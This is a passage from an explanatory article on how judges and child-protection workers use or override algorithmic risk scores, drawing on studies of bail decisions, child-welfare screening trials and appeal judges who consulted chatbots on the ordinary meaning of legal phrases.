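The judge also sees facts that the program does not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charge and notes from a pretrial services officer. In about 8% of cases the officer recommends overriding the program, nearly always in favour of detention, so the judge has two conflicting recommendations. She usually makes up her mind from the written report before the hearing, so if the 24-year-old charged with burglary has a new job, she will probably have decided before anyone can mention it. The video hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the defence lawyer says little.

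Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Some overrides of release recommendations may have been unintentional, because the researchers counted defendants who didn't pay their bail as detained, even if the judge had expected them to pay.

### Why overrides are hard to grade

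Suppose a judge and an algorithm consider the same 100 defendants, and each would release 85 of them. They disagree about 20 people.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 75 | 10 |
| Release | Detain | 10 | Unknown |
| Detain | Release | 10 | 4 |
| Detain | Detain | 5 | Unknown |

Of the 85 people the judge released, 14 (16.5%) committed misconduct. The algorithm would have released the same 75 people in the first row, plus the ten in the second, whom she detained. Its misconduct rate would have been 11.8% (10 of 85) if none of those ten had committed misconduct and 23.5% (20 of 85) if all of them had. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct only if at least five of those ten would have committed it, which court records cannot show.

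Researchers can't assume that detained defendants would have had the same outcomes as released defendants with similar scores, because the judge may have had good reasons to treat them differently. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the range of possible results is too wide to be useful. When Angelova and colleagues considered the best and worst cases for everyone in detention, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Risk scores in child protection raise a similar problem, since researchers can't observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed.

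The missing outcomes also affect the judge's incentives, because people can see her mistake when a man she releases commits a crime, but not when she detains a man who would have caused no trouble.

### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The court in the mid-Atlantic city assigns its judges to shifts, so whether a defendant gets a strict judge or a lenient one is largely a matter of chance. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes:

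1. They took all defendants at or below a certain risk score. Because of the rota, each judge had seen a similar mix of these people, but some judges had released nearly all of them and others fewer.
2. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those she released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct if everybody at or below that score went free, which is what would happen if the algorithm decided alone with that cut-off.
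3. They repeated this for many cut-offs, so that they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants as she did.
4. They counted the judges whose misconduct rate was higher than the algorithm's, with a correction for chance because some judges had few cases.

The equal release rates in the third step matter because a judge who wants to release more people than the city recommends will override the program often. That is a disagreement about policy and doesn't mean she predicts badly. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%.

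About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had released the same number of people, or about 300 extra offences a year. A more sophisticated machine-learning program using the same facts would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 points, so the city's simple points system was already close to the best possible with those facts.

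Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half. It also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the judges had released everybody, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Surprisingly, this implies that the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail were safer than those who went free, with a misconduct rate of around 9%. The judges may have chosen that badly, but the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 16%, the detained defendants would have been about as risky as the others.

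The 90% figure is more secure. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crimes, so the judges weren't simply focusing on the most serious risks.

### What the better judges did differently

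The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rank them reliably, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise, so the high-skill group may include judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. As a group, the high-skill judges still reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill judges increased it by 3.5 points. Performance in the first half of a judge's cases also predicted performance in the second half, so the difference isn't just luck.

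The more skilled and less skilled judges overrode the program at similar rates and similar risk scores, and gave similar weight to the facts it uses. Experience, gender, race, political party and a past as a prosecutor made no significant difference to whether a judge belonged to the high-skill group, but judges who had worked in law enforcement were 25 percentage points less likely to belong to it.

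Angelova and colleagues conclude that high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information the program lacks. Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom the officer had noted a warning sign such as a threat to the community, although both facts predict misconduct. They were also 10 percentage points more likely to demand cash bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford. High-skill judges more often imposed supervision, addiction treatment or a ban on contacting the victim.

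The low-skill judges also seem to have reacted more to dramatic events. The researchers looked at what happened after a judge heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges released 5.6 points fewer of the other defendants who came before them, although those people had nothing to do with the crime. High-skill judges showed no such drop. (The two estimates have standard errors of 2.2 points each, so the difference between the groups is itself just short of statistical significance.)

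In a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors, including race, when deciding on cash bail, while high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and financial resources.

These findings are hard to turn into a rule that lets only the best judges override the score, because even several years of data don't reliably identify most of them. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on the relevant facts, for example by considering what a defendant can pay before setting bail. This seems more practical, but nobody has yet shown that the skill can be taught.

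### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so that study can't show whether the score improved their decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could test this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* because they analysed a randomised trial. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, compared decisions with and without the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that combines nine facts about age and criminal history. A formula turns the score into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit.

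The analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge saw the program's recommendation in a random half of the cases, and the researchers also knew what it would have recommended in the other half.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| It was for cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
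| It was for signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the judge the recommendation reduced disagreements with it by about a fifth. In Tsuchiya and Baba's reoffending task, participants with one AI adviser switched in a third of the cases where they disagreed with it, so this judge appears to have been harder to influence than the volunteers.

Ben-Michael and colleagues defined a right decision by what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Cash bail was an error if he would have behaved well, and a signature bond was an error if he went on to miss court or commit a crime. Needless cash bail cannot be observed, for the same reason as needless detention, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how much the recommendation changes it. Suppose 75 out of every 100 defendants would behave well on a signature bond. Random assignment makes this number about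 the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these 75 without the recommendation and to 58 with it, needless cash bail rises from 15 to 17. The increase would also be two if the true number were 70 or 80, so researchers can measure the increase without knowing that number.

The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The researchers also found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing which recommendations to override.

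Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that such a trial may not show what would happen if a court adopted the score for everybody. The trial's only judge saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score that is missing half the time, or apply what she has learned from it to the cases without one. Either would make the two halves of the trial more similar and hide some of the score's effect. The rise in agreement shows that the judge didn't ignore the score completely, but judges in the mid-Atlantic city differed so much that one judge's results are weak evidence about judges in general.

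Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the program's recommendations had replaced the judge's decisions. The program did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. The paper dates from October 2024, so that model is at least two years old, and the result is weak evidence of how a current one would do.

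### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges would have done better by following the algorithm, while in Dane County the judge did better than the program. Much of the conflict between these findings comes from how the studies treat strictness.

The program in Dane County recommended cash bail for about 36 in every 100 defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25 when deciding without the program. The main analysis counts needless cash bail and a wrongly granted signature bond as equally bad, which puts a stricter adviser at a disadvantage when misconduct is rare. Only about 5% of defendants were accused of a new violent crime. If 5 in every 100 would commit one on a signature bond, a program that identified all five would still recommend cash bail for 31 people who didn't need it. A judge who imposed it on 25 people and missed all five offenders would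 make 30 errors, 25 of them needless cash bail. The program was therefore almost certain to do worse than the judge on violent crime, however well it ranked the defendants. Missed court dates and new crimes in general were more common, at 18% and 25%, so strictness alone doesn't determine the results for those outcomes.

Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting the algorithm's cut-off until it releases as many people as the judge. Their comparison shows whether the judge or the algorithm is better at ranking defendants by risk, while the Dane County comparison shows whose decisions cause fewer errors at the cut-off that officials actually chose. A score can do well on the first test and badly on the second. If the Dane County program did, officials could make the cut-off less strict and would not need to replace the program.

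The studies also evaluate different decisions. The Dane County study counts cash bail as the strict decision even if the defendant pays it the same day and goes home, whereas the mid-Atlantic study would count him as released. The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good, like the 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm elsewhere.

Only the Dane County trial tested whether the score helps judges, so the two studies do not contradict each other on that question. The trial's result is in line with the wider evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If most judges override the score often and are poor at choosing when to do so, even a good score will not improve their decisions much.

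### Recommendations as protection from blame

A recommendation can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of this in Kentucky. Court officers there used a checklist to score each defendant's record and circumstances out of 24, and could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the checklist stayed the same. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

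About 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had previously released only 32% of all defendants without demanding money. The legislature evidently wanted judges to become more lenient, since it would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14 to match their existing practice.

Judges did become more lenient after the law, though not nearly as much as it recommended. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Some of this increase could have come from the risk level itself, because the law also required officers to mention it in every case. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off score of 14. Before the law, those just below it were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision. Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points, so the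 recommendation seems to account for up to 6.2 points. Albright estimates that judges had heard the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and after allowing for the other cases she puts the effect at between 4.6 and 6.2 points. That is five or six more lenient decisions for every 100 borderline defendants, an increase of 30 to 40% from a base of 16%. Most of these defendants still faced money bail or detention.

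She found a similar change among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet the share of lenient decisions in these cases rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. A judge who releases someone without bail risks a public scandal if that person commits a crime, while nobody can prove that a harsher decision was unnecessary. When the law recommends release, the judge can say she followed it. Albright mentions judges in New York City who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But a judge who ignores a recommendation to detain takes more of the blame if something goes wrong. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people, and critics pointed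 out that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky results make it unlikely that judges became more lenient simply because they learned something new about the defendants, but they don't prove that concern about blame was the reason. The same pattern could have appeared because judges thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing with the recommendation was slightly less trouble than giving a reason for overruling it. Albright says only that her results are consistent with a change in the judges' incentives.

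In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants as the algorithm recommended. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. This is what we would expect if judges worry more about blame when the public is watching. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the additional detentions did little for public safety.

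This fits the idea that judges use the recommendation as protection, but they may simply have wanted to look tough on crime. Both motives lead to the same decision for high-risk defendants. For low-risk defendants, a judge who wanted protection would follow more release recommendations before an election, while a judge who wanted to look tough would override more of them.

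## Child-protection workers and predicted risk

American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of possible abuse or neglect a year and don't have the staff to visit every family, so workers have to decide, often within minutes, which reports to investigate. In some counties they now see a risk score when they decide. Unlike bail scores, which take account of the charge, these scores are calculated without considering the event that prompted the report. Two randomised trials have nonetheless found that children did better when staff could see the score. In one trial, workers didn't investigate any more of the high-scoring families than before.

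### The caller's account and the records

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old boy has a burn on his arm and that his mother's new partner has just moved in. The agency's records contain two reports of neglect from four years ago, which the teacher may not know about, but nothing about the burn or the partner.

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied a tool that uses only the records. It uses several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with child protection, to predict how likely the agency is to move the child from home into foster care within two years. It leaves out race and the new allegation. Workers see a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. The tool's area under the curve is 0.76, slightly better than the bail tools described above.

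The boy might score 9 because his history is short and old, but the burn could still justify a same-day visit. State law also limits how far workers can rely on a score. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and they should not investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

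The trial took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers read the new reports, looked up each family's history and discussed what to do until they all agreed. They investigated about 30% of reports.

When a household first appeared, a computer randomly assigned it to one of two groups. The team could see the score for one group but not for the other, the comparison group. Children joined their biological mother's group and stayed in it if they were reported again, as 42% were during the trial. Without this rule, the team would have seen scores for many children in the comparison group at their second or third report.

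Workers did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The same teams handled cases with and without a score, so habits learned from the score could have affected the cases without one, as Raji and Liu feared in the Wisconsin bail trial. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, and such an effect would have made the benefit look smaller.

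The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which cover children whether or not anybody investigated their families. This avoids part of the problem with bail decisions, where nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released.

In the February 2026 version of *Better Together?* by Grimon and Mills, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose score the team could see. An earlier version (2025) gave 29%. The earlier analysis found an average of 0.21 admissions per child when the team could not see the score and 0.15 when it could, and its standard error allows for a fall of about 6% to 51%. The revised figure is well within that range, and the trial is much better evidence that injuries fell than of how far they fell. The more detailed results below also come from the earlier analysis, so the current values may differ somewhat.

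Injuries were one of five outcomes that the researchers combined into an index of harm. The share of children with extreme values on this index fell from 1.6% to 0.5%, or by about 20 children. Confirmed maltreatment, the most direct measure, hardly changed, but hospitals recorded it so rarely that the trial could not have detected a moderate improvement. Recorded harm might also have fallen because parents avoided hospitals for fear of another report, but total hospital visits did not fall significantly, and neither did visits for cancer or COVID-19, which have little to do with maltreatment.

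### Better choices without following the score

In the current version of the paper, access to the score did not change how often workers investigated high-scoring children, though an increase would have been the obvious explanation. The total number of investigations also stayed the same. An early draft found that the decisions of workers with access to the score matched it slightly less closely than those of workers without access, but the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). Grimon and Mills later traced this result to 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that never consulted the tool. They removed those children from the analysis, which is reasonable because the score could not have influenced that group's decisions.

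Workers can get better at choosing which families to investigate without changing these rates. Suppose ten families with one child each all score 18, two of the children are in serious danger, and the team can investigate three families. A team that picks at random will reach 0.6 endangered children on average, while one that asks the right questions may reach both. Both teams investigate 30% of the families that score 18.

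The trial contains evidence of such exchanges. No investigator visited the families that teams screened out, so any difference in what later happened to those children must come from which families the teams chose. Those children came to less harm when the team had seen the score, although the difference was only marginally significant. Among the children whose families were investigated, investigators found injuries in 6% when the team had not seen the score and about 11% when it had. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves, so a high score is unlikely to have made them look harder.

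Grimon and Mills offer a simple model of how a score could improve such judgments. A worker's estimate of risk is a weighted average of what she expects for families in general and her impression of this one:

estimated risk = (1 − γ) × average risk + γ × impression

The weight γ measures how reliable her impression is. It equals the variance of true risk divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of her errors. Suppose average risk is 30 on a 100-point scale and her impression of the boy with the burn is 70. If γ is 0.5, she estimates his risk at 50. If the score helps her read the family's history correctly and γ rises to 0.8, her estimate becomes 62.

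The model can't be the whole explanation. A high score is evidence of risk, so workers who used it only to improve their estimates of risk should have investigated more high-scoring families. The researchers suggest that workers also considered how much a visit would help. A child may score 19 because of events the agency has already investigated twice, and a third visit may achieve nothing. The boy with a score of 9 may benefit more because something in his home has just changed.

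The teams' notes give some support to this idea. When the score was available, notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Perhaps the score summarised the history and left teams more time to consider what had changed. But the researchers chose these word groups after two other methods had found no pattern in the notes, and they can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded workers to consider the history.

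Grimon and Mills used the families without a visible score to estimate whether the county would have done even better by investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their estimate favored the program by assuming that no child would have suffered from losing a visit that the workers had chosen to make. Even so, the teams with access to the score did slightly better than the program would have done alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most bail judges, by contrast, did worse than their algorithm. Child-protection workers may have more to add because their score omits the new allegation, which is the central fact of the case.

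### Northampton County

A second trial tested a risk score at a different stage, when supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months in Northampton County. The trial randomised whether supervisors received the score with the usual case records.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
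|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams of workers, including a supervisor | Supervisors |
| Decision | Whether to investigate a report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| What was random | Access to the score, by household | Access to the score |
| Children with high scores | No more investigations or services | More services and foster-care placements |
| Main benefit | Fewer hospital admissions for injuries | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

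In Northampton, supervisors' decisions shifted toward the score. Services and placements rose for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. This looks much more like ordinary reliance than anything in the Colorado trial. The type of decision may explain the difference. Whether to investigate depends heavily on a new allegation, which the score doesn't include, while a supervisor choosing which open cases to watch is judging long-term risk, which is closer to what such scores predict.

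The Northampton benefit is also harder to interpret. A report depends on somebody deciding to make it, whereas a hospital treats a broken arm whatever the agency has done. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom callers would have reported, so some of the fall in reports could follow directly from the extra placements. That would still be a benefit if those children were in danger at home, but fewer reports alone can't show that they were. Families who receive services also meet more professionals who might report them, which would push the number of reports up. Neither trial shows how strongly staff at other agencies should follow a score, but both suggest that giving the score to people who keep the final decision can help.

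### When the scores were wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a technical fault created a test that an ethics board would not have approved. The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The first version gave separate scores for the risk that a child would be removed from home and the risk of another report to the hotline, and workers saw the higher of the two. If the removal score was 18 or above, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

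The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts, such as a family's earlier contact with the agency. Most scores were still correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the score displayed and the score the program should have displayed. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law required workers to investigate.

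Workers investigated 66% of all reports shown with the flag and 57% of the subset flagged by mistake. They were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Of the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. After those investigations, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Outside the highest range, workers showed little sign of recognising scores that were too high.

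Workers seem to have used the score without depending on it. Anyone who ignored the tool and relied only on the records would also have been unaffected by the fault, but workers' decisions changed when the tool arrived in August 2016. Reports that met the conditions for a flag had a 58% chance of being investigated before then and a 71% chance afterwards, although the county investigated about 45% of all reports in both periods.

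De-Arteaga and colleagues credit this mainly to the other information workers could see. They had the caller's account and could open the original records, where the missing history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who have always worked with a score may be less able to decide without one. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

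The 57% does not measure overreliance, because "wrong" here means only that the program would have given a different score with the right inputs. Some of the wrongly flagged families may have needed an investigation anyway. The workers also may not have known that anything was broken. A worker who reads a long history of neglect next to a score of 12 can decide to investigate without suspecting a fault in the database.

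### How workers argue with a score

Meeting transcripts can show what workers say when a score surprises them, which statistics like these can't. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts of 41 team meetings held in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each, and could see a score for some of them. They were supposed to form an initial view before looking at the score.

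When a score matched the team's own opinion, workers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw a worker criticise such a score. Scores in the middle of the range were little use to workers deciding whether to investigate. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score whom the agency later removed, which could have helped workers interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

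When the score contradicted their judgment, workers usually explained why they thought it was wrong. They said that the program gave too much weight to old events or to things like a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some explanations rested on mistakes about the program. For instance, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the program did not use criminal records.

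The researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details. After seeing the score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already reviewing another report about the same child. Across all the reports, scores were not significantly associated with final decisions.

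This resembles the confirmation bias of the quiz teams, who paid most attention to the AI that agreed with them. The workers had a better excuse, because the program didn't take the current report into account. But their habit of raising this objection only when they disagreed with the score is harder to defend. Neither a low score that supports closing a report nor a high score that weighs against closing it reflects a fresh burn described in that report.

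The Douglas County findings and the Colorado trial are more compatible than they first seem. In both places, workers rarely followed the score. The trial teams saw it after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, so it could influence which questions they asked. In Douglas County, workers saw it after an initial decision, when the easiest response was to defend that decision. No experiment has directly compared showing the score before deliberation with showing it after an initial decision. Eiermann and colleagues recorded an early period in which many workers knew little about the tool, and being on camera may have affected what they said.

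### Racial disparities and what the score predicts

Critics fear that scores based on old records will reproduce old discrimination. In Allegheny County, 13.5% of residents are Black, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced its scoring tool. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two reports would have had the same score. Afterwards, the overall gap in investigations was 3.3 points smaller. The gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

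Most of the change came from high-scoring reports, where the tool recommends an investigation by default. The researchers also found that workers differed less from one another in how they treated Black and white families. The study was not a randomised trial, and Vaithianathan led the development of such tools, so independent confirmation would be valuable. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, found only a slight fall in investigations of Black children and a slight rise in investigations of white children.

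The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, objected that a county has not succeeded if it narrows the gap by investigating more white families (NCCPR, 2019). An investigation can frighten a family even when it finds nothing, so a smaller gap does not by itself show that anybody is better off. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that needless investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and white children after the tool arrived. However, they judged both kinds of error by whether the agency later removed the child, so their evidence is only as reliable as the agency's removal decisions.

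The evidence above compares workers who have the tool with workers who don't, but measuring the effect of overrides requires comparing workers who have the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe such a comparison in a 2022 paper by Cheng and colleagues, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, which found that workers' decisions in Allegheny produced smaller racial gaps than the program alone would have. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise purely theoretical because the county never meant the program to decide alone, but it is still the relevant comparison for anyone who wants to restrict overrides. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills similarly estimate that following the program alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers' decisions did.

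Workers can reduce a disparity in the score, and the score can also reduce a disparity in workers' decisions. The model of the worker's estimate shows how the score could do this. Suppose two children each give an impression of 10, and the worker assumes an average risk of 30 for white families but wrongly assumes 50 for Black families. With γ at 0.5, she estimates 20 for the white child and 30 for the Black child. With γ at 0.8, the estimates are 14 and 18, so her mistaken assumption matters less. In the trial, access to the score reduced the investigation rate for low-scoring Black children to about the rate for other low-scoring children. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, and the researchers advise caution.

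Workers can correct the score only if they recognise what is wrong with it, and the hardest fault to see may be in the outcome it predicts. A score that predicts removal from home predicts an official decision, not maltreatment itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan that found reports about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than reports about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white children face equal danger, and an agency removes 31 of the Black children and 20 of the white children. A program that predicted these removals perfectly would rate the Black children as 55% riskier. Leaving race out of the program doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a family's earlier contacts with the agency may reflect the same unequal treatment.

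Predicting further reports instead of removals has its own problem, because a further report may reflect a neighbour's suspicion more than a parent's behaviour. Allegheny County originally predicted both outcomes. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that later versions of the county's model dropped further reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Those versions kept removal, which is at least a sign of serious concern.

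Using a removal score to decide on removals creates a further risk. If supervisors place more high-scoring children in foster care, the next version of the score will be trained on those placements, and its predictions will partly reflect the influence of the earlier scores. Hospital records provide an outside check. In Colorado, children with higher scores suffered more of the harm that hospitals record, so the score measures more than the agency's own habits. An agency could instead train its program to predict that harm directly. Grimon and Mills tested a rule of this kind and found that it was also unlikely to beat workers who could see the existing score, possibly because future hospital visits are hard to predict.

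## Appeal judges who consulted chatbots

Other people decide whether bail judges and child-protection workers see a risk score. Since 2024, a few American appeal judges have consulted chatbots on their own initiative and chosen what to ask. They published their questions with the answers, so colleagues and scholars could examine how much the answers depended on how the judges asked.

An appeal court decides whether the trial court applied the law correctly and whether the evidence could support the verdict, without retrying the case. Many American judges are textualists, who interpret a law as an ordinary reader would understand its words. Most textualists treat this ordinary meaning as partly a question of fact, according to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), an article by specialists in linguistics, computer science and law. Judges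 have traditionally used dictionaries and rules of thumb about language to determine ordinary meaning. Some now also use surveys and searches of large text collections.

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested adding chatbots to these tools in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell had dug a pit for a family and installed a trampoline in it at ground level. A girl allegedly hit her face on the wooden edge, and Snell's insurer argued that his policy covered only landscaping. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted. ChatGPT answered that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did not build playground equipment.

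### Thirty answers about a robbery

A few months later Newsom tried a more careful version of the method in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pulled a gun on a convenience store cashier, taken the money in the register and $40 worth of stamps, and left after about a minute (Rosenbaum, 2024). Nothing in the record suggests that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines add two levels to a robbery if anyone "was physically restrained". The trial court applied this increase, raising the offence from level 20 to 22, and Deleon appealed.

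The three appeal judges upheld the increase because their court's earlier decisions bound them. Under those decisions, a robber physically restrains a victim by leaving him no choice but to comply. But all three thought the decisions were wrong. In a separate opinion, Rosenbaum looked up "physically" and "restrain" in dictionaries and concluded that the restraint has to act on the body. Newsom agreed, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT. Its definition referred to "physical force or some kind of device".

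He then asked Claude the same question twice and got two slightly different answers, which worried him. On 9 August 2024 he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each, opening a new chat every time. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but Newsom identified in his *Deleon* opinion a "common core" of tangible force, applied through bodily contact or with an object. None of the answers mentions a gun or a threat.

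The answers vary because a chatbot builds each one from small pieces of text chosen partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely one. Newsom came to see this variation as a strength of the method. He argued that if every speaker of American English were asked what the phrase means, their answers would also differ in their details but share a core, and that core is the ordinary meaning.

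Repeating the question was a good idea, because it showed that the first answer wasn't a fluke. The comparison with a survey is weaker. Survey answers vary because the respondents differ, but Gemini's ten answers are random draws from one model. Changing the model's temperature setting would make them more or less varied without any change in how Americans speak. All ten answers begin with the same sentence, in which a person's freedom of movement "is restricted by another person or object against their will", and ten people would be very unlikely to use identical wording. A prosecutor could also argue that this sentence, without the examples that follow it, covers a cashier who is too afraid to move.

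Newsom preferred to ask the chatbots the kind of question he would look up in a dictionary. Although he knew that some researchers give models the facts of a case, he never asked whether pointing a gun at a cashier physically restrains the cashier. This left the decision with him, but the 30 answers don't directly address the disputed point.

Human judges have been far less unanimous. By Rosenbaum's count, at least five other federal appeals courts require more than a pointed gun, four side with the Eleventh Circuit's broader reading, and one weighs five factors. Part of the split probably comes from precedent and from the guidelines' official commentary, which gives "being tied, bound, or locked up" as examples. Even so, fluent speakers have argued over the phrase for decades, so the 30 definitions may match because the question was too general to reveal the ambiguity.

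### A dog in a hot car

In February 2025, judges on opposite sides of *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) used ChatGPT to argue against each other. They were hearing an appeal at the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, Washington's local appeals court. A trial judge had convicted Niya Ross of animal cruelty for leaving her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes on a September day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). All four windows were open by three to five inches. A passer-by heard constant barking and called for help, and firefighters freed the dog well before Ross returned. An animal control officer testified that Cinnamon "looked fine" but might have died if she had stayed in the car longer.

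Shanker and Howard voted to overturn the conviction because the prosecution had not shown how hot the car was inside or that Cinnamon had symptoms of heat distress, and they refused to rely on common knowledge instead. They thought shade and open windows might have kept the car tolerable. Deahl dissented. He thought the video showed the car facing the sun, and that anybody who has opened a car door on a hot day could conclude it was too hot inside.

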